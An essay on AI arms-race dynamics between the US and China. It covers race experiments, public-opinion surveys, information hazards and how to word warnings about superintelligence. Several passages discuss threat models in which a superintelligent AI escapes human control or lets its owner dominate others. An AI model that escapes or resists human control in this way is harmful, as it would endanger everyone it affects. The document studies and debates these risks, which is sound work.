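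Aschenbrenner hoped to solve this problem with a lead long enough to allow a pause. According to Rendall and colleagues, his plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. It also requires a government that would use some of its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would follow human wishes.

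Another proposal is for rivals to share safety research, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing safety research is the easiest of the proposals to carry out because it requires neither trust nor inspections. But an AI that reliably obeys its owner would also be more useful to a dictator, so sharing this research would not make dominance any less attractive.

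### Whether anyone could win a decisive advantage

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence. According to the editors' summary of his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that an attacker would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. A perfect defence against missiles would face the same problems. Even a country with an enormous lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon worries more that AGI might help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

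If he is right, AI cannot give a country a strategic monopoly, but it could still give it what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. The winner could outproduce its rivals, win wars against countries without nuclear weapons and set the terms of trade. But a nuclear-armed loser would keep its independence and might catch up.

Fearon also asks how people can define superintelligence if they cannot currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They also say that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as proof, but a weaker reason to expect the attacker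 to succeed, because a defender with advanced AI might also think of things nobody can now imagine.

A country would also need a very large lead, which rivals could prevent by copying or stealing its work. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a country at level 30 of AI capability might overpower one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Rivals can train their models on the answers of the leader's models, and discoveries usually cost more to make than to copy. Spies may also steal the model itself. AI companies are generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. But a thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model, and Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips than American ones.

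An intelligence explosion might extend one country's lead faster than rivals could close it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no country would hold the advantage. But this risk would not deter a government confident that it could control its own AI.

The winner would also have to turn its inventions into weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon and others who point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, and that robotics is advancing comparatively slowly. Cyberweapons need no factories, however, and Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Such an attack would be devastating, but any missiles the country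 had on submarines would survive it.

The sceptics have the better argument about leads of a few months, because a rival could steal a model in that time and would still have its nuclear weapons. Their case is weaker for AI that is far beyond human ability and years ahead of every competitor, since nobody has experience of such a system. But reaching that position would require avoiding theft, sabotage and loss of control. A decisive advantage therefore looks possible, but much less likely than people who talk of winning suggest.

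### Whether faster development would be safer

A false belief that AGI would give one country a decisive advantage could still start a war. The editors describe Mueller as arguing that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can do. Brundage similarly warns that a government might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear forces. Such mistakes are easy to make because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles. Two countries may each conclude that they are ahead and would win a war.

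Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, thinks this uncertainty is a reason to move faster. In her chapter, *Racing Toward Clarity*, she argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments must guess at one another's abilities and intentions. A faster and more transparent race could shorten that period and give everyone similar expectations. AGI itself might then help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

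Brundage takes the opposite view in the same volume. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will worsen as AI improves. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and such AI would also make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons.

Kreps is right that uncertainty can lead to war, but her proposal needs both speed and transparency, and a race gives competitors a reason to hide what they are doing. The arrival of AGI might not end that uncertainty, because governments would immediately wonder who was closer to superintelligence. In most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, competitors also took more risks when they knew how far their rivals had got. Inspections could reduce uncertainty without requiring anyone to go faster.

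### Arguments for restraint that advertise the prize

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and write that being first could bring an advantage lasting "for years—or indefinitely". They acknowledge that this prospect may lead governments to take bigger risks.

MAIM cannot work unless governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive, or nearly so, since nobody would bomb a data centre to delay an ordinary product. But a reader who believes this and doubts that rivals could stop it would have a reason to race, hide the work and strengthen its defences. The claim that superintelligence would be decisive is also much easier to remember than the details of underground cooling and corrupted training data. Wang, one of the paper's authors, had publicly urged America to win two months before it came out.

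Katzke and Futerman are less exposed to this problem because they assume the prize Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe only for the sake of argument. A reader who rejects that assumption also loses the reason to race. But they also say that a government unaware of superintelligence's importance would have no motive to race. To bring such a government into a treaty, someone would first have to tell it what it was giving up. Such an explanation probably did little additional harm in Washington, because the Commission had called for a race to AGI the month before they wrote. It would matter more in a capital where officials had not yet considered the idea.

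Fearon's argument avoids this difficulty. A government that accepts it has less reason to build AGI first and less reason to fear a rival doing so. But he also discounts the threat from superintelligence, so an official persuaded by him might see no need for a treaty to prevent loss of control.

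## What experiments and surveys show about race framing

Experimenters can control what people know about a race and then observe whether they race, which nobody can do with the founders of DeepMind or OpenAI. Researchers have paid strangers to compete in a simple AI race. They have also shown Americans different descriptions of an arms race with China before asking what the US government should do. But the researchers didn't warn participants in either experiment that the winner could rule the rest.

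### Pairs of strangers in an AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The paper analyses the choices of 338 of them. Most of the others had run out of time.

Each participant played a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

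The players also earned a little in each round. Each received 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player received 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whatever the other player chose, a player earned more by choosing Unsafe, which also always moved their company further.

Choosing Unsafe could hurt a player only at the end of the race, and only if they won or tied. They might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

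Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. The researchers had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe. They measured these attitudes by asking each participant to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70, but the choice of gamble did not predict behaviour in the race.

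The rules help explain why the higher risk made so little difference. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize instead of half. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that choice carried only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, whose members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This result does not clearly show that people take more risks when the risks are small, because the researchers ran the groups months apart and recruited different mixes of people. In the new group, 69 per cent of participants were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Once the researchers allowed for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe was not statistically significant.

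The researchers then looked for patterns beyond their registered predictions, so these results are more tentative. The clearest pattern involved the opponent's last move. In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70 per cent chance after an Unsafe one. But some pairs may simply have been more reckless than others. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated effect fell by more than half and was no longer quite statistically significant.

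First-round choices mattered less. The odds of choosing Unsafe later were about a third higher for people who had chosen it in the first round, and this link also weakened when the analysis included the opponent's moves and the state of the race.

The finding in the paper's title has the weakest evidence of the three. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe did not show the same pattern and, if anything, were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

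Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players use one of four strategies. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, players do best by always choosing Unsafe. At 60 per cent they do best by starting with Unsafe and then copying the opponent, and at 90 per cent by starting with Safe and then copying. The model reproduces the differences between the groups best when it includes a lot of random behaviour.

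The experiment is better evidence about how rivals react to each other than about warnings. If the copying is real, it supports the last link in the causal chain, in which one competitor's action makes another speed up. But the prize was always 100 units and everyone read the same phrase about supremacy, so the results don't show whether a larger prize or a grander description would have made people more reckless. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, as a lawsuit would, whereas human extinction would hurt everyone. The registered prediction failed, which is therefore mildly discouraging for proposals to restrain AI companies by making them pay for the damage they cause, though people may treat a possible loss of £2 very differently from the loss of a company.

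### Four descriptions of an arms race with China

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe, who worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults to test the effect of words rather than payoffs. They first told all respondents that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning (Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix B*).

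The first group read nothing more. The second read that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, and a quotation from a leaked memo calling China's programme a "21st Century Manhattan Project". The third read that both countries might deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, and Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The fourth read the same passage about losing control, but instead of Musk's warning it read Stephen Hawking's that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, along with his hope that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world".

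Everyone then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The table combines strong and mild opinions.

| What the group read | People | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
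|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening only | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Loss of control, with Musk on war | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Loss of control, with Hawking | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the text with Musk's warning had a statistically significant effect. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that this text reduced agreement with the investment statement by 27 per cent. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, so the figure can't mean that 27 per cent of people changed their minds. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average response fell from about 0.62 to 0.43, excluding "don't know" answers.

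Even this small effect may be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe compared three texts with the control group on two statements, and one significant result by chance in six comparisons would not be surprising. People who read Hawking's words saw the same passage about losing control, yet they supported military investment as much as the control group did. If Musk's text did have an effect, the mention of a world war probably mattered more than the idea that people might lose control of AI.

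The text urging Americans to stay ahead of China did not make its readers more eager to invest. This counts slightly against the idea that race talk creates support for racing. But the control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could only measure the effect of adding more detailed arguments, not the effect of the news itself.

Many people also saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports almost no correlation (−0.05) between answers to the two statements. The correlation was −0.12 among those who had read Musk's warning. Asking people whether they support cooperation therefore reveals little about whether they would give up racing.

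### American polls on leading and slowing down

By 2026 Americans had heard far more about competition with China. In June, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to be the AI leader. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, people rated the importance of U.S. leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Men and older people gave higher ratings, and people with no education beyond high school gave lower ones. RAND concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance.

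That conclusion may go too far, because someone can want their country to lead in AI without expecting the leader to dominate anyone. A voter who hopes American companies will sell the most software could also call AI leadership critical.

Support for leading in AI also weakens when people have to weigh it against safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents were. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll with a similar result, but a coalition of artists who want limits on AI commissioned that poll.

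America's New Majority Project, a political advocacy group, reached a conclusion less favorable to restrictions. In its poll, more people said Chinese leadership in AI was the greater danger to American safety than said rapid AI development at home was. The group says the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, though only a minority of respondents wanted rapid development. This result and Change Research's could both be accurate, because people may choose China when asked which danger is worse and still favor stricter rules when asked about rules. Neither poll split its sample at random and asked each half a different question, so comparing the two polls cannot show how much the wording changed people's answers.

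### What Chinese respondents say

Chinese respondents to public surveys support AI regulation at least as much as Americans do. The Jamestown Foundation published a survey in which 85 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed that their government should regulate AI and 6 per cent disagreed. The foundation compares this with an American poll from November 2022 in which 82 per cent supported regulation. In a study of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

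That study also included a conjoint experiment, which randomly varied the features of possible policies to find out which features people prefer. Chinese and American respondents both preferred to give authority to the government rather than to companies. But a government can regulate its own AI companies and still race with other countries, so support for regulation isn't evidence that people oppose a race.

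*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports another survey, conducted in January 2026, which asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about military uses of AI. It also measured how hawkish they were and how much they trusted the major powers. These questions could help explain who supports AI weapons, but they are less useful for learning whether people want their country to be first to superintelligence, because someone can oppose autonomous weapons and still want to win that race.

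All of these surveys covered the general public, so they provide no evidence about the Chinese officials and AI researchers who would decide whether to race. Chinese respondents may also be careful about criticizing government policy, and they have little reason to disagree when asked whether the government should regulate AI.

### How to test the claim directly

A direct test would randomly assign people to read a dominance warning, a loss-of-control warning, both, or neither, and then record whether they supported racing. Neither Zhang and Dafoe nor Fernández Domingos and Han ran such a test. Zhang and Dafoe came closest, but their text about staying ahead did not say that the winner could gain lasting control, their text with Musk's warning combined loss of control with war, and no group read both arguments.

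The fourth group should read an equally long text about AI that mentions neither a race nor a danger. At least one version of the dominance warning should not name China, because otherwise it would be hard to separate fear of domination from dislike of China.

The test's questions matter as much as its texts. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has two scales that researchers could reuse, each averaging three answers from 1 to 7. One measures support for slowing AI down, and the other measures support for banning advanced AI, including a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. But none of the statements mentions a rival, and a person could favour a global ban while wanting their own country to race until everyone accepted it. The test should ask separately whether a country should try to be first, whether it should slow down alone, and whether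 it should stop if its rivals verifiably stop too. A single question about slowing down would miss a difference found in several race models, where fear of a shared disaster does little to make competitors slow down alone but makes a joint stop much more attractive.

Such a test would also need many people. Suppose a dominance warning increased support for racing by roughly a sixth of a standard deviation, about as much as Musk's text reduced support for military investment. If adding a loss-of-control warning cancelled the whole increase, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect. If it cancelled only half, they would need about 4,500 in each group, or 18,000 altogether.

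The race game could test behaviour as well as opinion. Researchers could let some pairs compete for a much larger prize and make both players lose their earnings after a setback, whoever caused it. They could then vary what the players read while keeping the payoffs the same. If players who read a dominance warning chose Unsafe more often, the warning itself would have made them more reckless.

### Founders and presidents are unlike survey respondents

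Survey averages can miss the few people whose reactions matter most. If a warning about dominance persuaded 99 readers in 100 to support a slowdown and inspired the other one to start a laboratory, the survey results would suggest that the warning encouraged restraint. Starting OpenAI took only a few such people, among them Altman and Musk, and an experiment with a few thousand volunteers is unlikely to include anyone like them.

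Founders also choose to enter the race, whereas Fernández Domingos and Han put their participants into one. People who start AI companies are probably more ambitious and more confident in their own judgement than most, so a warning that frightens others might tempt them. The founders had discussed these ideas for years, while a volunteer who reads two paragraphs about them may forget them within a week.

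Unlike a volunteer, a president also has advisers, intelligence reports and voters to consider, and a decision to race involves Congress, companies and allies. These influences might restrain a leader who found the dominance warning exciting, or push a reluctant one into racing. A survey respondent gives up nothing by agreeing that the country should invest more in military AI.

The results from the public are more useful for judging what voters would accept. If most Americans would tolerate losing the lead in exchange for stricter rules, an official who says that the public demands a race is probably mistaken. To learn how the warnings affect decision-makers, researchers could randomly assign briefings to congressional staff, military officers or employees of AI companies. A few hundred such people would be too few to detect an effect as small as the one Zhang and Dafoe found. Most of them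 would also have heard both warnings already, so the experiment would measure the effect of a reminder, whereas Altman and Musk made their decisions in 2015, when far fewer people had heard either one.

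## How to warn of the danger without advertising the prize

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) catalogued the ways in which a true statement can do harm. He even allowed that thinking about threats to humanity's survival might do more harm than good, because anyone who has a good idea is tempted to share it. So when he described what the winner of an AI race could gain, three years later in *Superintelligence*, he knew that describing a danger can make it worse.

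### Attention and half-knowledge

Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for an idea that is dangerous even without technical detail. For example, once physicists knew that fission could power a bomb, a capable team could work out the rest. By 2014 the dominance warning was hardly new enough to count as an idea hazard, since he had published its central claim in 2005. It is closer to what he calls an attention hazard, in which talking about something already in print makes people notice it. His example is a country that talks mostly about defending itself against viruses, which shows an enemy with countless possible weapons which kind looks most promising. Similarly, a book arguing that one technology might let its owner rule the world makes it easier for an ambitious person to choose among many.

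Bostrom was thinking mainly of hostile readers, but Altman and Musk were sympathetic readers who recommended his book to others. Hiding the argument from hostile readers would therefore not have prevented OpenAI.

Bostrom also describes an ideological hazard, in which true information misleads people because they combine it with false or incomplete beliefs. An official might learn that superintelligence could be decisive in war and wrongly assume that whoever builds it will control it. Bostrom suggests that the best response to partial knowledge may be to tell people more, whereas an attention hazard is a reason to tell them less. How much to say therefore depends on the listener. More information might help an official who has never taken loss of control seriously, but it would have done little for Altman, who already feared superhuman AI when he proposed his lab.

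Bostrom considered only true information. If James Fearon is right that AGI could not overcome nuclear deterrence, the claim that a winner could disarm every rival is false, and people who know this should correct it in public.

### The letter of 1939

The best-known warning that helped to start a weapons programme began as an attempt to keep uranium from Germany. Leó Szilárd and two other physicists feared that the Germans would obtain ore from the Belgian Congo, and they approached Albert Einstein because he knew the Queen of Belgium, according to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020). In the letter he signed for President Roosevelt, Einstein went further, warning that Germany might be working on a bomb and urging the United States to begin its own research, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to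 Manhattan Project*.

Roosevelt first responded by setting up a committee and providing $6,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The government moved from research to development only in 1941, when British scientists were also pushing for it. According to the Nuclear Museum, the German programme never came close to a bomb, and by 1945 Szilárd was afraid of the American bomb.

With AI, as with the atomic bomb, fear of a rival who turned out to be far behind helped to produce the thing people feared. But Szilárd and Einstein asked for a programme, while Bostrom advised against racing. Their private letter reached a president who could order the work, weeks after Germany had started a war. Bostrom published a book that anyone could buy, and the readers who acted on such ideas were company founders. An atomic bomb also has no aims of its own, so the country that built it first could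 expect to control it.

### Saying nothing, or telling only officials

Before Szilárd asked for a bomb, he withheld his work on chain reactions and urged other physicists to do the same. He changed course only when he believed the Germans were building a weapon. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj suggests that people worried about AI should perhaps have kept quiet, as Szilárd first did. henryaj belongs to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk.

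The case for silence is strongest for the years before 2015. Few people had heard of the prize then, and a handful of them could start a laboratory. If the warning influenced even two or three founders, keeping quiet might have delayed their decisions without losing much, because governments were not yet acting on the warning.

But if the people who were afraid had said nothing, newcomers would still have learned about AGI, from people who wanted it soon. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that in 2000 his company Webmind was explicitly trying to build AGI in New York, and that Yudkowsky visited to persuade it to consider stopping. Yudkowsky was then an enthusiast himself. The next year, according to Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), he created a mailing list whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment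 when AI begins to redesign itself.

Trying to suppress a text can also attract readers to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Citizens also have a claim to know about a technology that might end their self-government or their lives. They can't object to what the winner could do with it if only the laboratories and their funders may discuss the subject.

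Private briefings avoid some of these problems. An official can ask questions, hear both warnings with their qualifications, and sound out a rival government before press coverage turns the issue into a contest. But people who aren't present can't correct false claims. When Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", Chinese policy experts had no chance to reply. A private warning can also help start a weapons program, as Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt did.

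Officials may also not know what the person warning them is doing. In July 2017 Musk begged American governors to regulate AI, which he called far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Gregory points out in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that less than a week earlier Musk had received Sutskever's plan for OpenAI to outdo everyone else in hardware. The governors would have had good reason to ask about that plan, but they could not have known of it. Secrecy is easier to defend for specific details, such as a weakness in a laboratory's security, than for the general claim that AI might bring dominance.

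### "Suicide race"

A warning only about loss of control leaves out the prize. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, gave such a warning the day after the U.S.-China Commission called for a programme to race to AGI. He argued in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) that any system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research. It could improve and copy itself, and nobody knows how to control such a system. He wrote that "an AGI race is a suicide race" and that the hope that AGI would give its creator power was false.

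He concludes from this that no government, China's included, has an incentive to build a machine that takes away its power, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). He therefore expects the United States and China to press everyone else to accept a moratorium, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. In the meantime, he wants governments to build powerful but controllable systems for science, medicine and defence, which he calls Tool AI. This part of his message is easy to overlook, but it gives officials who want a stronger country something to build instead of AGI.

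The phrase is memorable and answers the objection that America must not fall behind China, but it requires certainty that the race will end in disaster. Tegmark calls an uncontrollable intelligence the "almost inevitable" result of a race. Katja Grace, who had led the reading group on Bostrom's book, surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, and nearly half put the chance of extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. That is alarming, but a minister who hears "10 per cent" from one adviser and "suicide" from another may conclude that the second is exaggerating. In the contest with a shared danger, a 10 per cent risk still left a racer slightly better off for racing.

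Warnings that mention only loss of control also omit a danger. If engineers do learn to control superintelligence, its owners might be able to rule everyone else, and a public that had heard only about runaway machines would be unprepared. Such warnings also do not always discourage people from taking part. Hassabis was describing loss of control when he told Musk that machines could follow people to Mars, and Musk invested in DeepMind.

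### Whether it is a race at all

Grace's "AI Is Not an Arms Race" appeared in Time in May 2023. In an ordinary arms race, both sides spend heavily and neither gains, but a side that stops alone will lose. Grace argues that with AI the winner may be the AI itself, so a developer can lose by hurrying. Whether hurrying is a mistake depends on how much safer a slower pace would be, how much one developer's precautions protect the rest, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. She compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can sprint more carefully than someone else in the crowd.

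*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. This is a response to the common objection that the companies are obviously racing, since people can compete hard for something that brings them no reward. The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify endangering others and not trying to coordinate, on the assumption that their rivals can never be persuaded to stop. Grace imagines cities racing each other to drag wooden horses through their own gates, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

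This is the most useful of the arguments against the prize, because it puts the burden on anyone who wants to go faster to show that speed would help. But both of Grace's images still contain treasure. Someone who trusts his own footing will still sprint, and the man who worries about Bob reasons much as Altman did about Google. Grace was blunter in her earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), where she observed that people who fear a machine that will seize the world can try to build another one first or try to prevent anyone from building it.

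Another way to dispute the prize is to deny that AGI is close. In the summer of 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, did so, saying he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in menial work, such as autocomplete for coding. A year later Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, by the company's own count. An official who had relied on Marcus's assessment might by then have stopped listening, even though this does not refute his view about science. Such progress would do less to weaken Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence.

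### Naming domination and offering a way out

A warning about domination is easier to justify if it comes with something to do other than win. In an April 2014 article quoted in *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by an AI safety researcher, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Tegmark wrote that AI's short-term impact "depends on who controls it" and its long-term impact on whether anyone can. They raised the danger of domination first, but readers who finish the sentence also learn that the winner may be unable to control AI.

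Bostrom's book also proposed a remedy, the common good principle, but it did not prevent a race, perhaps because a founder can promise to share the benefits and still try to be first, as OpenAI's founders did. To stop a race, a remedy has to be something nobody can satisfy by winning, such as limits on training that inspectors can check, rather than a pledge to give away profits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew out of Yudkowsky's early work, takes a similar approach to its warnings about extinction. One team alerts the public and another helps policymakers respond, and MIRI says that stopping the race will require international coordination.

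Restraint takes longer than racing, because a minister can pay for a data centre this year but cannot sign a treaty without his rival. A warning is therefore more likely to work if it includes a first step he can take alone, such as admitting inspectors to his country's laboratories. It should also avoid naming an enemy. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that presenting AI as a contest of us against them wins government support but gives China a reason to race. A warning that anyone with a decisive advantage would be dangerous, including one's own president or employer, is harder to turn into a demand for a bigger budget.

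### Speaking openly about everything

Bostrom thought the best reason for complete openness might itself be an information hazard. Norms of truthfulness are fragile, and each convenient exception weakens them. If officials discovered that safety researchers had kept quiet about one danger for strategic reasons, they would have reason to doubt what those researchers told them about the other.

Openness has also had some success. Fortune (2026) describes how, for years, politicians could not safely say that AI could cause extinction. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, senators as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz were talking about it. Repetition had made the idea of extinction respectable, but repeating the claim about dominance makes that claim respectable too.

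Listeners can also believe in the prize and dismiss the danger, as Trump did when a reporter asked him about slowing down. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes at length the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the people giving the warnings should have expected this. In his view, they treated officials as predictable players who would respond sensibly to careful arguments, and did not consider what impulsive men would do with a technology they had heard would decide the course of history.

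A writer can be open, however, without giving every point the same prominence. Bostrom notes that a vivid account can arouse feelings that dry prose would not, and that choosing a better format and context can remedy some hazards. Comparing a country with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs adds little to the plain claim that its rivals might be helpless, but it encourages readers to imagine themselves as the Conquistadors. A writer could leave the comparison out and still honestly answer any question about what a winner might do.

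### How critics and defenders judge the record

The philosopher Émile Torres makes the most sweeping charge, writing in Salon that without the "doomers", people who expect AGI to destroy humanity, there probably would be no AGI race at all. Torres gives damaging examples of what they did besides warn. Yudkowsky's circle provided DeepMind with introductions and early money. Jaan Tallinn, who called AGI by far the biggest risk of the century, also led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic.

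Most of this evidence concerns money and introductions, though, and a person can warn of a danger without investing in it. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* distinguishes the former plan of Yudkowsky's institute to build a safe AI itself from the talks he gave and the introductions he made. The commenter doubts that the plan sped up the race much, since Hassabis probably didn't found DeepMind out of fear that the institute would succeed. The introductions are a stronger basis for blame. Even so, Torres's claim that there would otherwise be no race is hard to reconcile with the 2012 auction for Hinton's team, when big companies were already bidding for a technique that worked.

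Marcus argues that the doomers' exaggerated claims that AGI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity, made them rich, and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. His main example is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who turned on Anthropic in 2026 when Amodei resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for drones without human oversight. But Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps" part of the reason. The Pentagon had been buying AI from Palantir and Scale AI for years, and a defence secretary may want obedient suppliers whatever he thinks of AGI. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, is harsher about motives. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he describes the prophecy as a strategy for power that fulfils itself by attracting money and researchers. He adds that the claim of permanent dominance for whoever builds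 AGI first makes racing "seem patriotic rather than reckless".

The most uncomfortable criticism comes from inside the movement and is more about its research than its words. henryaj points out that Paul Christiano and Amodei helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it turned out to be essential for making chatbots useful. People worried about AI also helped work out how predictably models improve as they get larger, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway.

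Defenders of the warnings reply that somebody had to raise the subject. *Diary of a Doomer* describes a field where most researchers didn't want to hear about the risk. When the author told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said "That's cool" and described their computer vision work. He concedes that researchers widely criticized Bostrom's book, but says it "did get the conversation started". By 2016 a leading machine-learning conference had held a workshop on AI safety. He also rejects the idea that the warnings are a corporate scam, because AI safety predates DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

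That last point shows that the early writers weren't working for the companies, but it is also what Torres would expect, since a warning has to come before a company to inspire it. The defence and the accusation could both be right, because the same books and talks could have started a research field earlier than it would otherwise have begun and also encouraged a few readers to build what the field was studying. Whether the warnings did more good than harm depends on how much the safety research has reduced the danger, which nobody can yet measure.

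### One claim written three ways

Suppose an adviser wants to tell a company head and a defence minister what might follow from superintelligence. The simplest version is this:

> The first company or country to build superintelligence could rule all the others for good.

A company head who thinks that winning the AI race brings a decisive strategic advantage will raise more money, buy up chips, hide results and regard every safety test as a delay. Even a conscientious one may do much the same, to keep somebody worse from winning. A minister who shares this belief will ask for a national project and for ways to sabotage the rival's project. He may also start to wonder whether the company head is a threat to the government.

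The adviser could speak only of control:

> The first company or country to build superintelligence would probably lose control of it and suffer the same fate as everyone else.

Now the minister has no reason to pay for a crash programme and some reason to stop other people's. He will want to know what probability "probably" means, and if his scientists disagree, he may fund a modest programme just in case. The company head has a reason to stop, unless he thinks his engineers are the exception, as the founders of several laboratories have thought about theirs. In that case he may hire more safety researchers and carry on.

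A third version mentions domination but takes away the winner's side of it:

> If anyone, including us, came close to controlling a superintelligence, nobody else would be safe from them. We should open our largest data centres to inspectors now and propose that all sides stop at an agreed limit once inspectors can confirm that the others have stopped too.

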